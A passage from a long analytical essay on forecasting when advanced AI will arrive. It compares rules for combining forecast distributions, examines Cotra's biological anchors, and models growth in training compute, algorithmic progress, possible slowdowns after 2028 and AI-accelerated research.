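The same two opinions therefore put the chance of arrival before 2034 at 3, 49 or 81 percent, depending on the rule used to combine them. If the two views are rival hypotheses, averaging their quantiles is very hard to defend. The combined forecast gives a 71 percent chance of arrival from 2037 to 2045, although the late view gives those years only 15 percent and the early view gives about one chance in 30,000 to any date after 2037.

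The geometric average isn't much better in that case. It nearly discards the late view only because that view is less precise, even though the forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance of being right. If both views had the same width, the geometric average would give the same answer as averaging quantiles, with a single peak in 2041.

If the views are independent measurements of one date, a rule that favors the more precise one makes sense. The standard method multiplies the densities without taking the roots, which gives the same center of 2032.2 and a smaller standard deviation, 1.5. But measurements of the same thing shouldn't be this far apart. If both stated widths are honest, the gap between the two centers should have a standard deviation of

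√(1.5² + 6²) = 6.2 years

The actual gap is 20 years, more than three times as large. A gap that size should occur in about one in 800 cases, so either at least one of the views is overconfident or they are measuring different things. This check takes a minute, and a forecaster should run it before using any method that narrows the result.

The result of averaging quantiles also depends on the scale. The midpoint between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP is 10^34.5 on a logarithmic scale and 5 × 10^37 on a linear one. Averaging probabilities gives the same forecast on either scale, whether the forecaster merges the compute distributions before or after converting them to dates.

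### When a mixture has two peaks

Averaging probabilities doesn't always produce two peaks. Two normal distributions with equal weights and the same standard deviation produce them only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart:

two peaks if |μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ

A bell curve bends downward, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upward, like a valley, further out. When two bell curves of the same height and width have means more than two standard deviations apart, both bend upward at the midpoint between the means, so their sum dips there. If the means are closer, both bend downward at the midpoint, and the sum peaks there.

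Just beyond the threshold, the dip between the peaks is too shallow to notice. At a separation of 2.5 standard deviations, the midpoint is 13 percent lower than the peaks, and at 3 it is 36 percent lower. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) gives an example with a separation of 3, in which averaging the probabilities produces two clear peaks and averaging the quantiles produces one.

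Unequal weights make a second peak less likely. With the same separation of 3 but weights of 90 and 10 percent, the smaller component only thickens one side of the larger one. Unequal widths also change the threshold, but there is only one peak, whatever the weights, if the means are no more than twice the smaller standard deviation apart. In the example above, they are more than 13 times the smaller standard deviation apart. The density falls from about 13 percent a year in 2031 to a low of 0.2 percent, then rises to 3 percent in 2051.

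Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which would be enough to produce two peaks if they were the only anchors. But the other four lie between them, so neighboring anchors are never more than 3.5 orders apart, and the simplified components would have to be more than 7 orders apart to form separate peaks. Many hypotheses in the middle can therefore hide a sharp disagreement between the extremes, so a forecaster who draws only the combined curve should also list its components.

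### What past forecasts show

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. In tests on professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better whether the average of the probabilities was overconfident or underconfident.

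Averaging probabilities also has a theoretical drawback. If several forecasters are each well calibrated, so that events they call 30 percent likely happen 30 percent of the time, the average of their probabilities is generally too spread out. This doesn't apply to Cotra's mixture, because its curves are conditional. An economist's prediction already allows for the chance that other economists are right, whereas the curve for the long-horizon anchor gives the probabilities assuming that anchor is right. If the weights are correct probabilities, averaging such conditional curves gives exactly the right overall distribution.

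This distinction helps when combining different people's forecasts. Kokotajlo and Cotra have read each other's arguments, and each has presumably allowed for some chance that the other is right. Averaging their overall probabilities would count some of the disagreement twice, which is a reason to prefer a narrower distribution.

Experts are often overconfident, and averaging quantiles does nothing to correct that. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5 percent level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were accurate. If they had been accurate in every study, the test should have rejected it in about two or three.

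Results elsewhere are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite studies of electricity prices that favor each method, and one of wave heights that finds little difference. They suggest averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, but choosing the best angle requires past data, which forecasters of a one-time event don't have. According to Shandross and colleagues, averaging probabilities tends to give intervals that are too wide in short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term Covid-19 projections, where the individual models were more overconfident, averaging probabilities after trimming extreme values worked best. Those projections are probably the closer comparison for AI timelines, since AI forecasters also look far ahead and get little feedback. They also have much more room to disagree about how the world works than people forecasting quarterly inflation.

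### Defending the weights

Forecasters usually weight estimates by past accuracy or weight them all equally. Howerton and colleagues note that equal weights work surprisingly well in many fields, often as well as more elaborate schemes. Equal weights are attractive here because nobody can score the anchors on past arrivals of advanced AI, but the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Cotra counted ordinary neural networks as three of the six anchors, so equal weights would give them half the total. If they were counted as one hypothesis alongside the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, they would get a quarter.

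The simplified mixture shows which choices matter. In every row below, "none of them" has a weight of 10 percent, and exponents are rounded to the nearest half.

| Weights | Median requirement | Chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 10^35 | 12% |
| Short and long horizons swapped | 10^35.5 | 10% |
| Equal for all six anchors | 10^35 | 16% |
| Medium horizon only | 10^35 | 5% |
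| One third for the long horizon or cheaper | 10^39.5 | 5% |

The second row uses the swapped weights from Epoch AI's summary of the report and shows that the discrepancy is minor. The last row shows a bigger problem. Cotra estimated an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computing power would work, but could see how someone might put it closer to a third. If the difference goes to the evolution anchor, the median rises by four and a half orders of magnitude. So even by her standards, reasonable people could disagree about the weights enough to change the forecast greatly.

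Her procedure at least makes such a disagreement easy to locate. People find it hard to say why the genome anchor deserves 10 percent and not 15, but they can argue about whether the amount of compute evolution used would be enough, or whether developers can avoid year-long training examples. A forecaster who answers cumulative questions like these and gets the weights by subtraction gives critics specific claims to dispute. Reporting the forecast under a rival's weights, as the table does, also helps.

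### Assumptions the anchors share

The six anchors are not independent lines of evidence, because most of them use the same inputs. The lifetime anchor, the genome anchor and the three horizon anchors, which together have 80 percent of the weight, all depend on the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain is ten times faster than Cotra assumed, the lifetime and genome anchors rise by one order of magnitude, and the horizon anchors rise by 1.8 because the speed enters their formula twice. The median of the simplified mixture rises by about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

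A shared error like this doesn't make the mixture wrong. Each component includes the uncertainty about the brain's speed, and only one anchor can be right, so the errors of the others never enter the result. But the forecaster can't treat agreement between anchors as confirmation. The medians of the genome and medium-horizon anchors are only one order of magnitude apart, but this is weak support for either because both start from a running speed of 10^16 FLOP per second.

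Shared errors do more damage when the forecaster treats estimates as measurements. If two estimates each have a spread of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a spread of

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If the two estimates have independent errors, combining them reduces the spread to 0.71σ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the spread falls only to 0.95σ, so the second estimate adds almost nothing. Carlsmith's methods probably share some errors, since he chose the ranges for all of them and consulted the same experts. The spread of 0.83 in the earlier example is therefore too narrow to use in a real forecast.

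### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

Critics have long mocked the evolution anchor for being based mostly on nematodes. In 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He wrote that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average, and that removing all the others barely changes the forecast.

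Cotra's weights are roughly balanced around the medium horizon. They put 35 percent on anchors below it and 35 percent above it, including the 10 percent for "none". The weighted average of the six median exponents is 34.6, close to the medium horizon's 34.5.

Absurd estimates can cancel out without making the method that produced them sound. A nurse who averages a thermometer reading of 37 degrees with guesses of 0 and 74 will get the patient's temperature right, but the same method could easily fail on the next patient. If a way of generating hypotheses produces some that are irrelevant to the question, the others deserve closer scrutiny. Alexander acknowledges this possibility, writing that the model may have worked as intended, "or maybe it was just good luck."

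The reply is right that cancelling is no evidence for the method. The balance comes from weights that Cotra chose by judgment, and other defensible weights would upset it. The median also can't be used to check whether the extreme anchors are sensible, because it depends on how much weight lies on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away that weight is. Moving the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP raises the simplified mixture's median by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

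But the nurse's guesses are worse than the anchors. A temperature of 0 degrees is impossible in a living patient, whereas evolution did produce intelligence, and the computation it took is informative even if nobody would build AI that way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky treats the anchors as bounds. The evolution anchor's 10 percent then covers the whole range between the long-horizon and evolution estimates. Spreading it over that range would barely change the median.

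The high and low anchors also fail to cancel out in the tails. Dropping every anchor except the medium horizon cuts the chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough from 12 percent to 5 percent. The lifetime anchor contributes a quarter of that 12 percent with only a twentieth of the weight, and the short horizon contributes half. Anyone estimating how soon advanced AI might arrive therefore can't ignore the low anchors because the high ones seem to balance them.

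Alexander's case for the medium horizon also has a weakness. He rules out the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds without being AGI. This confuses METR's horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, with Cotra's, which concerns the length of training examples. Under her short-horizon anchor, brief training examples will be enough at around 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and no training run had reached that level when he wrote. If long skills keep emerging from training on short problems, weight should shift from the long horizon to the short one, and the two will no longer balance.

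## Converting a compute distribution into dates

A forecaster who thinks advanced AI needs about 10^35 FLOP still has to work out when a developer will have that much compute. That date depends on the growth path, which is the effective compute of the largest training run in each year. Forecasters have paid less attention to the growth path than to the compute requirement, although a mistake about the growth path can move the date just as much.

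### What makes training runs grow

The physical size of a training run depends on how many chips the developer pays for, how fast they are and how long the run lasts. For example:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40 percent of top speed × 90 days ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates a similar figure for the largest models that companies trained in 2024. Multiplying the total by algorithmic progress then gives effective compute.

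Annual growth factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the physical compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. The cost of training has grown 3.5x a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these two factors gives 5.2x, close to the measured 5x.

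The cost figure already includes longer training runs, since using the same chips for longer costs more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been lengthening by about 1.4x a year and are unlikely to last much longer than a year. It attributes about a third of compute growth to this lengthening, though on a logarithmic scale 1.4x a year is only about a fifth of the total 5x growth. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

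### Assumed and measured growth

Cotra in 2020 and Davidson in 2023 expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it has. Scott Alexander's comparison on Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6x a year for their forecasts and 10.7x for the growth Epoch AI measured. Crox's post gives 2.5x and 12x for the same two rates.

The two measured figures differ only in the growth rate of physical compute, which is 3.6x a year for the 10.7x figure and 4x for the 12x figure. Both rest on the assumption that algorithms become about 3x as efficient each year.

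The two baselines are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5x is for the default settings of Davidson's online model, in which spending on chips grows 19 percent a year faster than the world economy and the share of chips used for training grows 55 percent a year. Combined with 3 percent economic growth, slowly improving chips and better software, these rates give about 2.5x. Alexander's 3.6x is for Cotra and Davidson together and includes algorithmic progress of 1.3x. That leaves 2.8x for physical compute, compared with about 2x in Davidson's settings. The 3.6x may also be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute.

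The table shows how long growth at each rate would take to cover the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP and Cotra's median requirement of 10^35.

| Source of the rate | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cover twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's online model | 2.5x | 0.40 | 30 |
| Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 3.6x | 0.56 | 22 |
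| Measured, according to Alexander | 10.7x | 1.03 | 12 |
| Measured, according to Crox | 12x | 1.08 | 11 |
| 2026 compute growth, algorithms at 3x | 15x | 1.18 | 10 |
| 2026 compute growth, algorithms at 10x | 50x | 1.70 | 7 |

Starting from 2020, the second row gives about 2042 and the third about 2032. Cotra's actual median was around 2050, so growth in her forecast must have slowed over time. Growth also slowed in Davidson's model, which capped the share of chips used for training at 10 percent. Once the share reached that cap, physical compute grew only about 25 percent a year.

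Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, Crox's lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox's main estimate of around 2030 is an average across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. By Crox's account, the new growth rates explain only part of the shift to 2030, which Alexander attributes to Epoch's numbers. The rest comes from the lower compute requirement, which is the more debatable change.

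### A rate taken from image classifiers

Most of the error in the assumed growth came from algorithmic progress. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises Alexander's 3.6x a year to 8.3x, and the twelve orders of magnitude take 13 years. Correcting only physical compute gives 4.7x and 18 years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

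Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three years, or roughly 1.3x a year. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark and measure every improvement, but could not do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for just under a third of the gap between her figure and Epoch AI's 3x, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

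Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in compute for it, while many remained to be found for harder tasks. He reports that the measured rate can vary tenfold with task difficulty. A forecaster therefore needs a rate for tasks near the limit of what AI can do.

### Why later estimates still disagree

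Estimates of the rate still vary widely despite better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. That estimate includes the training that models receive after learning from text.

The interval is wide partly because researchers often fit a trend to the few models that reached the same ability with less and less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A trend fitted to those two models alone would have the compute needed for that performance falling by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, each year.

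Researchers are also measuring different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds progress of only 1.6x a year with training data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16x to 60x a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. A developer who is catching up can save a great deal of compute by training on a larger model's outputs. The first developer to build advanced AI will have no such model to learn from, so the catch-up rate is probably too high for a forecast of first arrival. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that technical progress has mattered most for models below the frontier, while progress among the most capable models has come mainly from more training compute.

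The assumed rate of algorithmic progress also changes the estimate of current effective compute. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, at 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP. After five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 10x a year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10^31, which is already above the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. A forecaster who raises the rate for past years must also raise the starting point, or the forecast will be inconsistent.

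### Better algorithms or bigger runs?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem with estimates of past efficiency gains. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern network, measured the effect, and could account for less than a factor of ten of that gain.

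They then compared two designs at different scales. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs are the older networks they replaced. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the early transformer's advantage grows to 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6:

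352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the gain that seems to come from a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from two, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models.

The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2x.

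The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the results for 2023 are extrapolated over more than four orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and reinforcement learning, which have probably mattered a great deal since 2023. But if even half of the efficiency gains depend on scale, it is a mistake to forecast physical compute and algorithms separately and multiply the two forecasts.

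*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the alternative. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality, A, by training compute, T. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help while A is smaller than T, but once A reaches T, they contribute nothing until somebody trains a larger model. The paper also offers the more hopeful interpretation that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If runs stopped growing, researchers might look for a different kind of improvement.

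Whether algorithmic progress depends on growth in physical compute matters most when that growth slows. Suppose growth in physical compute falls from 5x a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) to 1.5x (0.18), and algorithmic progress had been adding another 0.48 orders a year. If algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, effective compute still grows by 0.65 orders a year. If it slows in proportion, effective compute grows by only 0.30 orders a year, and each order of magnitude takes more than three years.

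### The conversion rule

Let x(t) be the exponent of the effective compute available at time t. Under the crossing rule, the chance of arrival by then is the share of the compute distribution at or below x(t). In a short period, the growth path passes through a thin slice of the distribution, and the probability in that slice becomes the chance of arrival during the period. So:

probability per year = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained per year

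If the next order of magnitude of compute has a 5 percent chance of being the one needed, compute growth of 3.6x a year gives a chance of about 2.8 percent a year, and growth of 10.7x a year gives 5.1 percent.

Fast growth therefore turns wide uncertainty about compute into a range of only a few years. In the simplified version of Cotra's mixture, the middle half of the probability covers eight orders of magnitude. Crossing that range takes 14 years at 3.6x growth a year, 8 years at 10.7x and less than 5 at 50x. The same uncertainty about the requirement can produce a vague forecast or a fairly precise one, depending on a growth rate that the forecaster may have chosen quickly.

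### A worked slowdown

Suppose the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The system hasn't arrived yet, so the forecaster removes the 0.8 percent of the distribution below zero and scales up the rest to total 100 percent. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

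The height of the compute distribution at 4 orders is

0.290 / (2.5 × 0.992) = 11.7 percent per order of magnitude

At year 4 the chance of arrival is therefore running at 11.7 percent a year. A moment later, the growth path is climbing a quarter as fast, so the chance drops to 2.9 percent. It then creeps up again, because the compute distribution is still rising. The growth path reaches its highest point, at 6 orders, in year 12, where the height is 16.1 percent per order:

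16.1 × 0.25 = 4.0 percent a year

| | Steady growth | Slowdown after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year just before year 4 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Chance per year just after year 4 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chance per year at year 6 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Chance per year at year 12 | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Median | 6.0 years | 12.1 years |
| 80 percent interval | 2.9 to 9.2 years | 2.9 to 24.9 years |

The distribution over dates has one peak under steady growth and two under the slowdown, although the forecaster has a single hypothesis about compute in both cases. The slowdown changes nothing before year 4, so the early end of the interval stays the same. Each order of magnitude beyond the fourth takes four years instead of one, so the slowdown causes much longer delays for high compute requirements than for low ones.

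The second peak appears only if the slowdown comes before the growth path reaches the top of the compute distribution. If the slowdown came at 7 orders of magnitude instead, the chance per year would drop and then keep falling.

The second peak appears only if the slowdown is also abrupt. If growth instead declines gradually after year 4, with the part above 0.25 shrinking by 28 percent a year, there is a single peak of 11.8 percent soon after year 4. The median falls from 12.1 years to 6.7, because compute grows by another two orders of magnitude while growth is slowing. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has to specify both when it will start and how quickly it will happen.

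### Will growth slow around 2030?

According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the total for a while if they take a larger share of it, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. If a developer buys a tenth of all new computing power, and its purchases grow 4x a year while the total grows 2.5x, it will be buying half of the total in about three and a half years. After that, its purchases can't grow much faster than the total.

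80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, describes what might limit that industry. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, growth would depend on building new factories. Those need lithography machines that only ASML produces, and world chip production might grow by only 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 percent more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 50 percent a year, whereas it has recently grown 3x to 5x a year. Electricity might also limit growth, since AI chips could use 4 percent of the US supply by 2028 and would use 40 percent after a further tenfold increase.

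Large projects also take longer to build. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but a new data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. By this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate covers a company's whole stock of chips. If the company devoted more of those chips to its largest training run, that run could keep growing for another year or two.

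Money is also getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year.

Training data looks like less of a constraint than it once did. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that there would be enough data by 2030 for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's level, runs would pass the bottom of that range in 2028 and reach about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030. Developers now also use models to generate much of their training data.

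None of these limits is fixed. xAI built its first large data center in 122 days, and a company earning trillions of dollars from AI could pay several times the usual price for electricity or finance new chip factories itself. Still, growth in physical compute seems more likely than not to slow after about 2028. The evidence for an abrupt stop is much weaker, since most of these constraints tighten gradually.

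### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to the length of tasks AI can complete. In the paper's model, task length depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Once compute has grown steadily for long enough, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The growth rate of task length is too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of task length.

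When the model uses OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI that succeeds half the time on tasks taking a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed to reach the higher reliability happens after growth has slowed.

Two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a check on part of the model. Within each family, the algorithms were the same and only the compute varied. Task length rose roughly in proportion to a power of compute, with some flattening at the highest compute levels. If the flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Allowing for human researchers as well as compute makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead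 of 50.

Data since then fit strict proportionality less well. The length of tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and, according to 80,000 Hours, now doubles every four. Under the model, compute growth should also have sped up by about three-quarters, but Epoch AI's figures show no speedup close to that. The paper also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, which rules out AI greatly speeding up AI research. Its dates are better read as an estimate of how much delay a slowdown in compute growth could cause if AI does not greatly speed up that research.

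### Growth rates need distributions of their own

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, called Cotra's model overconfident because it treated the rates at which computing became cheaper and algorithms improved as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time." Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the typical forecast in 2026.

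Suppose that growth in the worked example is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 orders of magnitude a year, with no slowdown. The median falls only slightly, from 6.0 years to 5.6. But the chance of arrival within three years rises from 11 percent to 21 percent, and the chance that it takes more than twelve years rises from 1 percent to 17 percent. A forecast that uses a single growth rate can therefore get the median almost right but leave out most of the chance of a very early or very late arrival.

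Even a forecaster who knew the requirement exactly would need a range of dates, because the growth rate is uncertain. With physical compute growing 5x a year, Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for algorithmic progress gives total growth of between 10x and 250x a year. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 12 years at the slower rate and 5 at the faster.

One way to estimate the range of physical compute is to multiply investment in the largest cluster by performance per dollar and by the length of the training run, with uncertainty in each, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does. In its middle scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and investment then grows by 20 percent a year. In the cautious scenario, the cluster costs $30 billion and investment then plateaus, while in the aggressive one it reaches $1 trillion. The cautious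 and aggressive scenarios differ by 1.5 orders of magnitude in 2030 spending alone.

With this many uncertain inputs, forecasters usually run a simulation:

1. Draw a compute requirement from the compute distribution.
2. Draw the growth of spending, chip performance and algorithms, along with the date and speed of any slowdown.
3. Move forward a year at a time, updating effective compute and allowing for any help AI gives to research.
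4. Record the first year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.
5. Repeat many thousands of times and count the arrivals in each year.

In the second step, the forecaster has to sample related inputs jointly. In the earlier case, physical compute adds either 0.70 or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add either 0.48 or 0.12. If the two slow down together, gaining six orders of magnitude takes either 5 years or 20. If the simulation samples them independently, half of its runs pair fast growth in one with slow growth in the other and take 7 or 9 years, which can't happen if algorithms depend on compute.

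The amount of compute required and the growth of available compute are probably related too. If advanced AI is close, revenue should rise sharply, and developers will be able to spend enough to overcome shortages of chips and power. If it is far away, revenue may disappoint and investment may collapse. A simulation that treats the two as independent will give too little probability to both very early and very late dates.

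### When AI speeds up its own development

AI that does AI research can speed up the growth of effective compute just before the requirement is met. Suppose six orders of magnitude remain, with physical compute adding 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms adding 0.48. At a constant rate, this takes about five years. If AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress for the last three orders of magnitude, it takes about four. Alexander reports that when Davidson added this kind of feedback to Cotra's approach, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

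The largest effect would come from acceleration that could continue without new chips or human researchers. Each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find but also increases the amount of research AI can do. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI's research work, the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty and progress speeds up.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits this condition into two. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to learn new tasks quickly enough that those left to people don't become a bottleneck. The paper's central estimates of the return to research are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and anything above 1 is enough. Both 95 percent intervals extend well below 1, and acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of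 the simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about this outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerate in this way, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. In a timeline simulation, this rate therefore raises effective compute directly and also affects whether growth takes off. A forecaster who samples the two effects independently will place the earliest possible arrivals too late.

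Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. This omission is the main reason for doubt. If most efficiency gains come from larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might soon run short of improvements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) still concludes that there is a good chance a compute shortage would not stop the acceleration. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* identifies another limit, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of automated workers and combining their results. In February, Epoch AI estimated about a 15 percent chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a single year.

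## When a forecast should have two peaks

A forecast should have a second peak only if the forecaster thinks some distant years are more likely than the years leading up to them. Many people expect advanced AI either within a few years or much later, but this is often a forecast with one peak and a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give a 40 percent chance to the next three years and spread the rest evenly over the following sixty. "Soon or much later" is a fair summary of that forecast, yet after the third year no year is more likely than the one before it.

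### What makes the curve rise again

Let h be the chance that advanced AI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived already, and let S be the chance that it hasn't. Then:

height of the curve = h × S

S can only fall, so the curve falls even when h stays the same. It rises only when h grows fast enough to make up for the loss:

yearly growth of h, as a fraction of h > h

If h is 5 percent, it has to pass 5.25 percent within a year. That is a small increase, but it still requires something to improve after a bad stretch. A sudden drop in the curve requires only that progress slows and stays slow.

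### Inputs that stop growing quickly

The most common argument that advanced AI will arrive either soon or much later is that developers can't keep increasing what they put into it. In his 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, Benjamin Todd adds a shortage of researchers to the limits on chips and electricity. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If steady progress requires the research workforce to double every one to three years, talented researchers will probably start to run short in the early 2030s. Todd describes a race for AI to either earn enough to pay for its own growth or start doing the research itself before about 2028 to 2032.

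The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said in 2025 that it was "this decade or bust" for advanced AI, but "bust" overstates his own forecast. According to Forethought, Patel adopted an illustrative curve of Todd's as a fair picture of his uncertainty about when AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The curve's median is 2032, so half of the probability falls after that year.

Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if only the growth of computing power slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth slowed too. In the second case, h falls to between 29 and 40 percent of its former level, and nothing in the argument would make it rise again.

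Todd assigns rough probabilities of 40 percent to a fast scenario, 30 percent to a medium one that ends before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029 and the last 30 percent is spread over thirty years, the chance of arrival is about 13 percent a year, then 5, then 1, which is a drop followed by a tail. But Todd also says that the numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the medium scenario to the last one gives 13 percent a year, then 0.8, then 1.8, which creates a low second peak. The graph shouldn't include a peak that depends on which day the forecaster made the estimate.

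A slowdown can produce a real second peak if most of the compute distribution still lies ahead when it happens, as in the earlier example where growth fell to a quarter of its rate in year 4. That example assumed the forecaster knew the date of the slowdown. The table shows how the chance of arrival per year changes when the forecaster doesn't know it. In the middle column, the slowdown is equally likely to come any time from year 2 to year 6. The last column assumes an even chance of either that sudden slowdown or a gradual one starting in year 4.

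| | Abrupt, in year 4 | Abrupt, between years 2 and 6 | Abrupt or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before year 4 | 11.7% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Just after year 4 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Year 6 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Year 8 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Year 12 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

When the date of the slowdown is uncertain, the sharp drop becomes gradual and the second rise is barely half a percentage point. The second peak disappears when we are unsure how abrupt the slowdown will be. The last column is the most realistic of the three because most limits on chips, power and people tighten gradually.

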